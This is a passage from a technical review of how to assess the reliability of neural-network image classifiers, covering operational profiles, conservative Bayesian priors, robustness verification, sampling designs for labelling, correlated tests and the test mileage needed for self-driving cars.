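Pietrantuono and colleagues object that conservative methods typically require longer and more expensive testing than accurate ones. They propose treating the operational profile as another uncertain quantity and learning it from use.

The assessor divides the inputs into partitions and describes uncertainty about the share of inputs in each one with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1. The failure probability within each partition has its own beta distribution. Both kinds of distribution are easy to update, because the assessor only has to add the numbers of inputs, failures and successes observed in each partition to their parameters.

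In one example, a web service handles 4,000 requests in five partitions and fails five times. Its expected failure probability is 0.0026 under an assumed profile that gives the least reliable partition a 10% share and the most reliable a 40% share. Swapping those two shares raises the probability to 0.0052 on the same evidence. If the assessor instead learns the profile from the 4,000 requests, the result is 0.0025. This is twice the observed failure rate of 0.00125, because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to each partition.

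The expected failure probability depends only on the average estimate of each partition's share. A team that thinks silt makes up either 0.01% or 0.19% of images, with equal probability, gets the same expected value as a team that is sure of 0.1%. The first team's uncertainty affects only the spread of the distribution of λ, so a safety assessor should also check the probability that λ exceeds the required bound.

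When the profile changes over time, old observations can be misleading. Pietrantuono and colleagues therefore run several models that use different lengths of history, and choose the one that best fits the latest requests. In a contrived example, five partitions start with equal shares of the requests, and after 800 requests the shares change to between 5% and 30%. For about the next 5,200 requests, a model that discards its history fits the new data better than one that keeps all of it.

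Updating the shares of the partitions corrects the reliability estimate only if the error rate within each partition stays the same. If silt clouds become thicker, for example, the old error rate for silty images no longer applies.

### Attackers do not follow a profile

Adversarial examples can arise by accident, through noise or changing light, or because someone is trying to deceive the classifier. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) covers only accidental ones, because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe by a probability distribution over inputs.

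An attacker can find an input that the classifier mislabels and submit it repeatedly. A λ of one in a million under ordinary use does not protect against this, because the attacker does not choose inputs at random. If attackers supply one input in 1,000 and succeed half the time, they add 0.0005 to the failure probability, which is five times a claimed bound of 0.0001.

Past data are a poor guide to either number. How often people attack depends on what they stand to gain and which weaknesses they know about, and they will change their methods when developers fix a weakness. Formal verification is more useful here than a failure rate. A proof that a norm ball contains no errors holds however the attacker chooses inputs within the ball, but it does not cover larger changes or attacks that start from a different image.

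### Finding the errors that matter in use

Even without attackers, a team that wants to improve a classifier has to decide which errors to look for. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1984 article in which E. N. Adams reported that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software would take 5,000 years of normal use to show up. Finding such bugs does little for reliability, so Zhao and colleagues propose looking for "operational adversarial examples", meaning ones that are relatively likely to occur in use. This is a stricter requirement than realism, since a realistic image can still show something that the robot will hardly ever encounter.

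The 2021 paper outlines a plan but reports no experiments. Developers first learn the operational profile. They then select starting images that are both likely and error-prone, search near them for natural-looking errors, retrain the network and assess its reliability. They repeat these later steps until the network is reliable enough.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, develop the search into a working method. They judge how common each image's features are using much the same compression and density estimate as the image version of the cell-based model. Measuring directly which images are likely to have errors nearby would use up the tests they are trying to save, so they rely on indirect signs, such as how steeply the network's prediction changes around the image. They multiply the score from these signs by the estimated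 density and select the highest-ranking images.

A genetic algorithm searches for errors around each selected image. It starts with noisy copies, keeps the more promising ones, mixes their pixels and makes random changes. At first it favours copies that bring the network closer to a wrong answer. Once most copies are misclassified, it also favours those that look more like the original. The search stays within a radius smaller than r, so the true label should not change.

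Huang and colleagues report that the method finds less noticeable errors than existing methods do and that fixing these errors makes the network more robust. However, they fit the density to the training data, and the OP may differ from existing data, as the 2021 plan stressed. If the training set is balanced, the method will find errors that are likely when all classes are equally common. Selecting the highest-ranking images could also concentrate the search in one high-density region, such as images of the digit 1 in MNIST.

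The share of errors found in such a search is not an estimate of λ, because the search targets inputs that are likely to cause errors. Dong and colleagues call this kind of search "debug testing", as opposed to "assessment testing". An engineer can still estimate λ from a biased sample if they know how likely each input was to be chosen. For example, suppose a program flags 1,000 of 10,000 operational images as suspicious. The engineer tests 200 random images from each group and finds 20 errors among the flagged images and one among the rest. The raw error rate is 5.25%, but weighting each group by its size gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.45%.

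Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo developed a method of this kind for neural networks in 2021. According to Dong and colleagues, it uses signs of likely misclassification to choose tests while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. Huang's method does not allow such a correction because it can never select images below the cut-off.

The number of errors fixed also does not show how much λ has fallen. Fixing a thousand errors with a combined probability of 0.000001 lowers λ less than fixing three with a combined probability of 0.0005. Retraining may also introduce new errors elsewhere. To find out whether λ has fallen, the team needs labelled inputs from the OP that it did not use to find or fix errors.

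## Turning robustness evidence into a prior belief

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), an assessor must state, before testing starts, that λ is at most ε with probability θ. For a neural network, both numbers need evidence. In the 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues proposed that developers could find this evidence in how they collect the data, design and train the network, and verify it afterwards.

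### Three sources of error

The framework equates λ with the network's generalisation error, which learning theorists commonly split into three parts:

λ = (λ − λ_A) + (λ_A − λ_B) + λ_B

Here λ_A is the lowest error rate that any network with the same architecture could reach, and λ_B is the lowest that any classifier could reach. The first difference is the estimation error, which arises because training did not find the best network. The second is the approximation error, which arises because the architecture may not allow the best classifier. The last term, λ_B, is the Bayes error. For example, if a network mislabels 1.2% of inputs, the best network with that architecture mislabels 0.4%, and the best possible classifier mislabels 0.1%, then the three parts are 0.8%, 0.3% and 0.1%.

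Zhao and colleagues match these parts to stages of development. Developers reduce the approximation error when they choose an architecture and the estimation error when they train the network. They estimate the Bayes error, at least implicitly, when they prepare the data. For a safety-critical network, the ultimate goal is to reduce the first two errors to zero.

The idea comes from conventional software. John Rushby and Bev Littlewood described programs as "possibly perfect", and on this view the checks developers perform on aircraft software are best understood as evidence that its pfd is zero. Similarly, an assessor might have some confidence that a network's estimation and approximation errors are both zero, which would make λ equal the Bayes error.

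But the Bayes error is above zero when people disagree about labels. Suppose 1% of images are ambiguous, and for each one, 70% of people choose one label and 30% choose another. A classifier that always chooses the majority label will still disagree with a randomly chosen person on 0.3% of all images. It has only a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests, whereas a perfect program would pass them all. A single failure would show that a program isn't perfect, but it would be weak evidence about whether the classifier is as good as it can be. An assessor would also have to know the Bayes error to use it as ε.

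The framework's definition of λ does not allow for such disagreement, because it assumes that every input has one true label. A classifier that always gave that label would make no mistakes, so the Bayes error would be zero. The cell-based model's assumption of r-separation also implies a Bayes error of zero. To allow for ambiguous images, the definition would have to give each input a probability for every label.

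It is also hard to find evidence that the other two errors are zero. Zhao and colleagues point to research on finding globally optimal networks, but training minimises the error on the training data, and the network that best fits those data need not have the lowest λ. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Dong and colleagues tested had a training error of 0.13% and a test error of 16.28%. The 2020 paper works out one link between a development activity and λ, for formal verification. It leaves the link for most other activities as an open challenge, in which expert judgement and past experience seem unavoidable.

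### Verifying most of a line

In this example, each input is a point on a line. For each data point, a verification tool proves that the network gives the same label to every input within distance d of it. Let ε be the share of the line outside these verified intervals. If all inputs are equally likely, the next one will fall outside the intervals with probability ε. If the network is also right everywhere inside them, λ is at most ε. The paper calls this a "lower bound", but its formula correctly gives an upper bound. With 45 separate intervals of length 0.02 on a line of length 1, the verified share is 0.9, so λ is at most 0.1.

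The assessor can't be certain of this bound. The verification tool may have a bug, or an input inside an interval may have a different true label from the data point at its centre. Zhao and colleagues assign a probability of 1 − θ to such doubts, which gives

Pr(λ ≤ ε) = θ

CBI requires this kind of statement. If an assessor puts the chance of a fault in the tool at 1% and the chance of a problem with the labels at 2%, the total doubt is at most 3%, whether or not the two are related, so θ is at least 0.97.

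The argument has two further conditions. The network must label the data point itself correctly, because otherwise the proof guarantees a wrong label throughout the interval. An engineer can leave out intervals whose centres the network gets wrong. The second condition, that all inputs are equally likely, is harder to satisfy. If 40% of operational inputs fall in the unverified tenth of the line, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.4. According to the paper, other profiles can replace the uniform one, but then the assessor has to know how much of the operational profile (OP) the intervals contain.

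Dong and colleagues later suggested a similar use of proofs inside the cell-based model. When a verified region is smaller than a cell, they would set the cell's unastuteness to the proportion of the cell that the region covers, which they call conservative. The bound should instead be the proportion the region does not cover. If the region covers 20% of the cell, the classifier could be wrong in the other 80%, but their rule would give an unastuteness of 0.2.

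### The same argument for images

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, and all possible images form a unit cube in 784 dimensions. A ball of radius 0.1 around one training image has a volume of at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, so even if a tool verified all 60,000 balls, they would cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the cube. A radius of 0.3 raises this only to about 10⁻¹⁶⁹. With a uniform OP, ε is then practically 1, which adds almost nothing to what an assessor knows without any verification, that λ is at most 1.

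But real digits are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, and the bound could be useful if most operational images fell inside verified balls. An engineer could check this by collecting new images, without labelling them, and counting how many are within 0.1 of a verified image in every pixel. If 3 out of 1,000 are, the estimated bound on λ is 0.997. For handwritten digits, the share of images inside verified balls is probably close to zero, because moving a pen stroke by one pixel changes some pixel values by much more than 0.1.

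If the balls did contain 99.99% of operational images, the team would hardly need a neural network. A program that returned the label of the nearest stored image would be right on every image inside the balls, as long as each ball had a single true label and balls of different classes did not overlap.

### From an error bound to a prior

The cell-based model avoids this problem by estimating how often the classifier is wrong in each region instead of counting every unverified region as a failure. Zhao and colleagues meant it to supply prior knowledge, which they call "quite hard" to obtain for deep learning. In the two-dimensional Siemens example, it gives a 97.5% upper bound on λ of 0.0049, so it seems natural to set ε to 0.0049 and θ to 0.975.

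However, 97.5% is a frequentist confidence level, which describes the procedure, not the probability that λ is below 0.0049. Zhao and colleagues write the formula as if λ had a normal distribution, but the formula's variance comes from the sampling errors of the estimates. Reading the result as a probability about λ is roughly equivalent to assuming a flat prior, the kind of assumption CBI was designed to avoid.

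Even an assessor who accepts this reading has to allow for doubt about the model. The two-dimensional version relies on six assumptions, among them that the data represent the OP, that every cell has one true label and that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of them and reads the confidence level as a probability. Then

θ = 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.8775

This calculation is cautious in that it counts the bound as false whenever an assumption fails, although the bound might still be true by luck. But 90% is demanding, because if the six assumptions were independent, the assessor would have to be 98.3% sure of each. One of them, independence between cells, is strictly false, so the 90% can only mean that the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the bound to hold.

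Raising the confidence level would not help much. The published interval is so narrow that the 99.9% bound is only about 0.000005 higher than the 97.5% bound. Using the 99.9% bound would increase θ to 0.899, and no confidence level could bring θ above 0.9. The statistical calculation also does not measure the main source of doubt, which is the model.

### The complete calculation

Suppose the requirement is that λ is at most 0.01, and the assessor wants to be 99% confident of this. With θ at 0.8775, the starting odds are 0.8775 to 0.1225, or 7.16 to 1, and they have to reach 99 to 1. By the CBI formula, each failure-free test multiplies the odds by 0.9951 / 0.99. The number of tests is therefore

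n = ln(99 / 7.16) / ln(0.9951 / 0.99) = 2.626 / 0.005138 = 511.1

so 512 tests are enough. A frequentist with no prior needs ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2, or 459 tests. The assessor who did all the work of building a prior has to run 53 more tests than the one who did none.

In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues say that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings". The frequentist result limits how often unacceptable classifiers pass, here to 1%. The CBI result is a lower bound on the probability that this particular classifier is acceptable, given the stated belief.

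A supplier's records could show the difference. Suppose that 1,000 of its classifiers have a λ just above 0.01 and 100 have a λ of 0.0049, and that each one takes 459 tests. About 10 of the bad ones will pass, which is the 1% that the frequentist test allows. But most of the good ones will also fail at least once, so only about 10 of them will pass. Roughly half of the classifiers that pass are then unacceptable.

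That is also why the prior saves so few tests here. A run of 459 failure-free tests is only about 10.6 times more likely if λ is 0.0049 than if it is 0.01. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives a confidence of 98.7%, just short of the target. With the same θ and an ε of 0.001, 291 tests would have been enough to reach it.

The calculation also depends on what the published table's variance column contains, which is unclear. If it does hold variances, the upper bound is about 0.0088 instead of 0.0049. The higher bound is so close to the requirement of 0.01 that the assessor would need about 2,200 tests.

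Suppose the prior is wrong. The Siemens classifier's measured test error was 1.8%, which would fail the requirement. If that is its real λ, it would fail about nine of 512 tests on average, and its chance of passing all of them would be about 1 in 11,000. Operational testing would almost certainly expose an error this large in the prior.

It would not expose every exaggeration, because 512 tests without a failure multiply the odds by about 13.9 whether or not the evidence justified the θ the assessor entered.

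### Counting the same data twice

The 512 tests have to be new, because results that have already contributed to the prior would be counted twice. An assessor who starts with a θ of 0.5 and uses the 512 tests once reaches a confidence of 93.3%. Using them first to raise θ to 0.933 and then again as operational tests gives 99.5%, without any additional evidence.

It would be easy to make this mistake with the cell-based model, because Dong and colleagues use one dataset to estimate r and the OP and to label the cells. If an engineer then ran the classifier on the same points and counted the right answers as operational tests, those points would enter the calculation again. Using training points would be even worse, because the classifier has already learned their labels. In the Siemens example, it mislabels only 0.05% of them.

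The random inputs drawn inside the cells or balls cannot serve as operational tests either, because CBI assumes independent draws from the OP and these inputs are neither independent nor drawn from it. Dong and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with more cases around each original data point. These cases help measure how the classifier behaves near that point, but 10,000 noisy copies of one photograph test it on only one scene.

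An assessor can avoid double counting by setting aside a random part of the operational data before anyone builds the prior. This leaves less data for the cell-based model, so more cells have no labelled point. The assessor must also keep the reserved data from anyone tuning the classifier or choosing between versions, because choosing the version that passes the most tests makes the results look better than they are.

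Leaving out evidence is also a mistake. An assessor who knows about the 1.8% test error can't state a θ of 0.8775 from the cell-based model alone without a good reason to think the test data were unrepresentative. Another group measured an average error of 0.47% on its own classifiers for the same problem, which lends that view some support but is not a measurement of this classifier.

### Where θ could come from

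The framework leaves the choice of θ open. Zhao and colleagues suggest using established methods for eliciting expert judgement and systematically collecting data on development, such as how often verification tools are wrong. They see the difficulty as common to every safety argument, because anyone who approves a system has to decide how far to trust the evidence, whether or not they write down a number. This is a fair defence, but CBI still requires assessors to specify a value for θ.

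In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues describe a way to base θ on experience. An assessor would find out what proportion of similar systems that had passed similar verification proved free of safety faults after long operation, then reduce that figure somewhat out of caution. Successful simulated operation could then raise it. They had in mind cars with relatively simple safety subsystems that might not use machine learning, so that engineers could verify them by conventional methods, but an image classifier on its own has no such subsystem.

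The history would also have to be long. If 20 earlier systems all met their targets, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the success rate of such systems is above 86%. Raising that bound to 90% takes 29 systems, all of which met their targets. Someone must also have verified that each system met its target. For an ε of 0.0049, this takes about 610 failure-free tests per system at 95% confidence, or nearly 18,000 for all 29. That is about 35 times the 512 tests in the example, so the effort makes sense only if many later classifiers can use the same history.

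Salako and Muhammad (2025) list further kinds of evidence for a partial prior, including successful operation in other environments, the quality of the development process, and the reuse of code blocks that engineers have already analysed in detail. Such reuse has no obvious equivalent in a trained network, because the network's behaviour depends on all its weights together.

Other methods break the judgement into smaller pieces. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to combine the suitability of the data, the model's uncertainty about its predictions and the adequacy of testing into an overall confidence in a machine learning component. *CUBICS* (2026) discusses methods that turn tests, field data and near misses into explicit confidence in safety claims. These approaches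 make an assessor's reasoning easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply and justify the probabilities that connect each piece of evidence to the conclusion, just as they would for θ.

Many image classifiers fail often enough for a few thousand labelled images to give a good estimate of λ, whereas reactor software fails so rarely that experts never learn whether their judgements were right. Researchers could therefore apply the cell-based model to many classifiers, measure each one's error rate on a fair sample from its OP, and count how often the upper bound held. That proportion would directly estimate θ, and would account for doubts about the assumptions without anyone having to judge them one by one.

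Dong and colleagues' published results for synthetic and standard image datasets allow a small version of this check. They cover seven classifiers, three on two-dimensional data and four on images. For six of them, the test error is higher than the model's upper bound on λ. The exception is the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, whose estimated λ was far above its test error. Some of the test sets may not represent the OP, and seven classifiers are too few for a reliable figure, but these results don't support a θ near 0.9. If θ were one in seven, the worked example would need 1,243 failure-free tests.

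### Has anyone carried out the whole procedure?

A full demonstration would take a real classifier, derive ε and θ from verification or robustness evidence, and then update that belief with new operational tests. None of the three main papers does this. The 2020 framework has no case study, though Zhao and colleagues say they plan to conduct some. The 2021 paper and its journal version estimate λ with an upper bound, but neither turns that bound into a prior nor runs the operational tests that would follow. A limited literature search found no other work that completes all the steps.

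*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses a method similar in form. A safety function succeeds in s of t development trials, then in y of n operational trials, and the updated estimate of its success probability is (s + y) / (t + n). This is a complete Bayesian update, but the prior comes from earlier tests instead of verification, and it is a full beta distribution instead of a partial belief combined with a worst-case assumption.

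In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the closest recent work from the CBI literature, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They extend CBI to treat unnecessary interventions and missed dangers as separate kinds of failure. Their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two of each. They show that records which do not distinguish the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

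In Salako and Muhammad's method, the assessor states a prior confidence that the classifier meets its target, but the paper does not derive that confidence from a robustness analysis of a network. Labelling is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without braking. Salako and Muhammad treat these labels as correct and do not model uncertainty about them.

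## How much operational testing a claim needs

An engineer can also estimate λ directly, without cells or priors, by having people label a random sample of images from the operational profile and counting the network's mistakes. This requires independent tests, correct labels, and a network that stays the same.

### What a random sample costs

With n labelled images, the standard error of the estimate is √(λ(1 − λ)/n). To reduce this error to a tenth of λ, the engineer has to find about 100 mistakes, however rare they are. That takes 9,900 images if λ is 1% and about a million if it is 0.01%. Showing only that λ is below some bound takes fewer images. A bound of 0.01% at 95% confidence requires 29,956 tests without a failure, which would take one person about 83 hours at ten seconds per image.

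Some labels take far more than ten seconds to obtain. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to check a network it has bought on its own patients' scans. Scans are easy to collect, but finding out whether a tumour is malignant may require a biopsy.

Labelling mistakes also limit how strong the claim can be. If people mislabel one image in 1,000, even a perfect classifier will seem to fail about that often. Rechecking every apparent failure removes most of these false alarms, but it misses cases where the labeller and the classifier made the same mistake.

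### Choosing which images to label

The classifier is right about most images in a random sample, so researchers have looked for ways to choose more informative images to label. Li and colleagues first tried sorting the images by the network's confidence. They put the 80% with the highest confidence in one group, the next 10% in a second and the last 10% in a third. Of the images they labelled, 20% came from the first group and 40% from each of the other two. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of all images corrects for the uneven sampling.

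On three networks trained normally on handwritten digits, the variance of this estimate was between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of random sampling. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, this estimate needed 20% to 38% as many labels for the same precision. Li and colleagues also trained three networks on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0, and there the variance was about three or four times that of random sampling.

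The allocation of labels explains this result. If confidence is unrelated to error, the group with 80% of the images has the same error rate as the others but gets only a fifth of the labels. The variance is then 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling, and the measured values were 3.3, 3.8 and 2.9. The method therefore works badly when a network makes errors with high confidence, which is one of the problems operational testing is meant to detect.

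Li and colleagues' main method uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer to choose which images to label. It starts with 30 random images and adds five at a time. At each step it compares 300 random groups of five and keeps the one that makes the sample's outputs most similar to those of the whole dataset. The estimate is the unweighted share of errors in the sample, so it depends on the sample being representative. Across 20 experiments, the estimate's variance was between 0.375 and 0.708 times that of random sampling, so about half the labels were enough to match random sampling's precision.

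Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tried this method on five networks and did not find the same saving. Its precision (the inverse of the mean squared error) was 0.83 to 1.05 times that of random sampling on four networks and 2.5 times on the fifth. They ran each method only 30 times per network, so a ratio between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance.

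Their own method, DeepEST, deliberately looks for errors. It picks the first image at random. After that, four times out of five it favours images the network seems likely to get wrong, for example because its confidence is low, and otherwise it picks at random. To correct for this, it divides each newly found error by the probability of choosing that image. If an image was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, an error on it counts one-tenth as much.

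The table gives results for 200 labels. One version of DeepEST uses only the network's confidence. The combined version also uses an image's distance from the training data, measured inside the network.

| Network | True error rate | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Relative precision: confidence | Relative precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
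| MNIST, ConvNet5 | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 1.32% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet12 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

On every network, the version that found the most errors gave a less precise estimate than random sampling. The combined version did much better on the two accurate networks but possibly worse on two of the others. On the two least accurate networks, even the best version found fewer than three times as many errors as random sampling, short of the 5 to 30 times that Guerriero and colleagues claim.

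Later comparisons have not settled which method to use. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, added five sampling designs and reported that they beat the older ones in almost every setting. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested DeepEST, those five designs and six others on 17 models that classify program code. With 200 labels, DeepEST's typical error in detecting duplicated code was 0.049 to 0.059, depending on the signal used to identify suspicious inputs, compared with 0.025 for random sampling. DeepEST was also worse than random sampling on the other two tasks, and one of the five designs from 2024 had errors up to almost five times those of random sampling.

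Two simpler designs consistently beat random sampling. They sort inputs into groups with similar risk scores, sample at random within each group and weight the results by group size. Judging by its published errors, the more accurate of the two needed roughly 40% to 95% as many labels as random sampling. However, the 17 models had error rates between 1% and 58%, so an engineer can learn little from these results about a classifier that fails once in 10,000 inputs.

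Clever sampling reduces the number of labels needed to test such a classifier, but not the number of images. Even if an engineer labelled all 10,000 images in an operational dataset and found no misclassifications, the 95% upper bound on λ would be 0.0003.

The other limit applies to failure-free runs. In Li and colleagues' first method, the confident group has 80% of the images but only 20% of the labels, so it is four times as common in operation as in the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for mismatched profiles therefore gives a bound on the probability of failure four times as high as a failure-free random sample of the same size would. An engineer can avoid this higher bound only with separate evidence that the network rarely fails when it is confident.

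### When one result predicts the next

A robot that hovers in front of an object it misclassifies will repeat the error in frame after frame. Ten minutes of video at ten frames a second gives 6,000 images, but if the scene changes only every five seconds, they may provide little more evidence than 120 independent tests. Taking one frame from each scene would solve most of the problem, as long as the engineer can tell where each scene begins.

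Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give assessors a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation. They use a model published by the statistician Jerome Klotz in 1973, which adds one number to the usual model of testing. Call it δ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The overall failure probability is still λ, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is

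P(n successes) = (1 − λ) · [1 − (1 − δ)λ / (1 − λ)]ⁿ⁻¹

If δ equals λ, failures are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − λ)ⁿ. If δ is larger than λ, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. For example, if λ is 0.001 and δ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. The classifier then has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, compared with 5% if failures were independent. The engineer would need about ten times as many tests to bring that chance down to 5%.

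At δ = 1, every test gives the same result as the first, so a system with λ = 0.001 has a 0.999 probability of passing all tests, however many are run.

### Why a long clean run can be weak evidence

An assessor rarely knows δ, but may be able to say how likely dependence is. In Salako and Zhao's first theorem, the assessor supplies a complete prior for λ and two probabilities, φ₁ for negative correlation between successive results and φ₂ for positive correlation. The remaining probability is assigned to independence. The theorem identifies the joint prior for λ and δ that fits these inputs and gives the lowest confidence in the required bound. In this worst case, positive dependence has the extreme value δ = 1 and occurs in systems that fail to meet the requirement.

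Their example is a nuclear protection system that must have a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. Three assessors all expect a pfd of 10⁻⁴ on average, but they are 60%, 63% and 83% sure that the system meets the bound. Each assigns a 5% probability to negative dependence and 5% to positive dependence. The next table applies the theorem to the second assessor. It ignores negative dependence, which makes practically no difference when there are no failures.

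| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Guaranteed confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 17% |

The fall in the last column occurs even though every test succeeded. A good system whose tests are independent becomes less likely to pass them all as the run grows, because its pfd is small but not zero, while a bad system whose results always repeat remains just as likely to pass. A million successes therefore favour the bad system with repeating results. Salako and Zhao mention two ways this could happen in practice. The test inputs might all be easy, or the procedure for checking answers might miss failures. For an image classifier, for example, the labellers might accept whatever label the network suggests.

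The result depends on allowing δ to be exactly 1, which is possible because the assessor states how likely positive dependence is but not how strong it could be. If evidence showed that failures come in runs of at most ten on average, the assessor could rule out any δ above 0.9. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests, and confidence would rise again. The team could support this limit by spreading its tests over many missions and secretly adding images with known errors to check that the labellers catch them.

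A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), replaces the full prior for λ with the usual partial belief, a probability θ that λ is at most ε. It also allows for failures during testing. In one example, an assessor is 70% sure that a nuclear protection system contains no faults. A perfect system passes every test, so success can no longer drive the assessor's confidence down. Instead, confidence approaches θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ₂), where b is the required bound and φ₂ is the probability of positive dependence between tests. If φ₂ is 5%, the limit is 93.3%, however long testing continues. To reach 99%, the assessor would have to reduce φ₂ to about 0.7%.

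Salako and Zhao also report how a small doubt about independence affects the bound. If the assessor believes the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵, rather than zero, 100,000 successes give a 99% upper bound of 0.000047 under independence. With a 0.35% probability of positive dependence, the bound rises to 0.1. They call this an increase of four orders of magnitude, though the ratio is about 2,100.

The doubt is less damaging than that comparison suggests. With a θ of 70%, which reproduces the paper's bound under independence, the guaranteed confidence in the original target of 10⁻⁴ is still 98.7%. The bound jumps only because the assessor requires 99%, which is just out of reach for any strict bound, and the same doubt would hardly matter to an assessor who required 98%.

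### How far a self-driving car must drive

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, a question that Zhao, Salako and their co-authors later took up. The benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is an independent test, the frequentist formula gives 275 million miles without a fatal accident for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

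Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no prior evidence about the car. In their 2020 study, Zhao and his co-authors let the assessor start with some confidence that the car is about a hundred times safer than a human driver, with a fatality rate of at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. They also assume that the rate is no lower than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The following figures come from applying their theorem to two levels of prior confidence.

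| Prior confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ | Miles needed with no fatal accident | Miles needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| No prior (frequentist) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

If an assessor can justify 90% prior confidence, the required test distance falls by three quarters, and the fleet would finish in just over three years. Prior confidence of 50% hardly reduces the distance.

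After a single fatal accident, both assessors with a prior need far more miles than the one without, because the worst-case prior puts the whole belief in a safe car at the floor. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to 0.92 billion, but an assessor would struggle to find evidence for one floor over the other.

Miles are not independent either, because heavy rain can make a car err repeatedly. When Salako and Zhao applied their second method to this example, a few isolated accidents could eventually lead to more confidence than no accidents would. This is because an accident followed by many safe miles rules out the most damaging explanation for a clean record, which is that results simply repeat forever. But if the initial belief in positive dependence is at least as strong as the belief that the car is safe, the guaranteed confidence after isolated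 accidents is zero, however far the fleet drives.

### Failure rates near one in a billion

Some requirements are far stricter, such as the failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour associated with catastrophic failures in aircraft. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing cannot establish rates this low. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

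A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another t hours without one. Ten failure-free years are therefore weak evidence that a system will run without failure for the next 100,000 years.

Stronger prior beliefs reduce the testing needed, but not to a practical amount. An assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ needs 2.7 billion failure-free hours to become 99% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁹, compared with 4.6 billion without a prior. If the team can run only 100,000 hours of tests, the assessor must already be 98.9999% sure before testing begins. Testing then adds less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so the claim rests almost entirely on the prior.

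Testing on this scale can still reveal a system that is much worse than expected. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100,000 hours of testing will produce about ten failures. But the tests cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻⁹, because a system with either rate would almost certainly complete them without failing.

The gap is even wider for image classifiers. If every mistake were catastrophic, a classifier processing ten images a second would need a λ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to achieve a rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The classifiers that Dong and colleagues assessed had test errors between 0.8% and 16%.

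### When the network is retrained

Retraining changes λ, so test results for the old version do not automatically carry over to the new one. If a project retrained its network every month, no version would be in use long enough to collect the evidence in the examples above.

An assessor can apply some of the evidence from the old version to the new one by arguing that the new version is no worse. Salako and Zhao report that their 2020 work with Littlewood and Strigini showed how conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can use such an argument. The method uses a joint prior for the two versions' failure probabilities. It also applies when a system moves to a new environment, if there is evidence that the system is no more likely to fail there.

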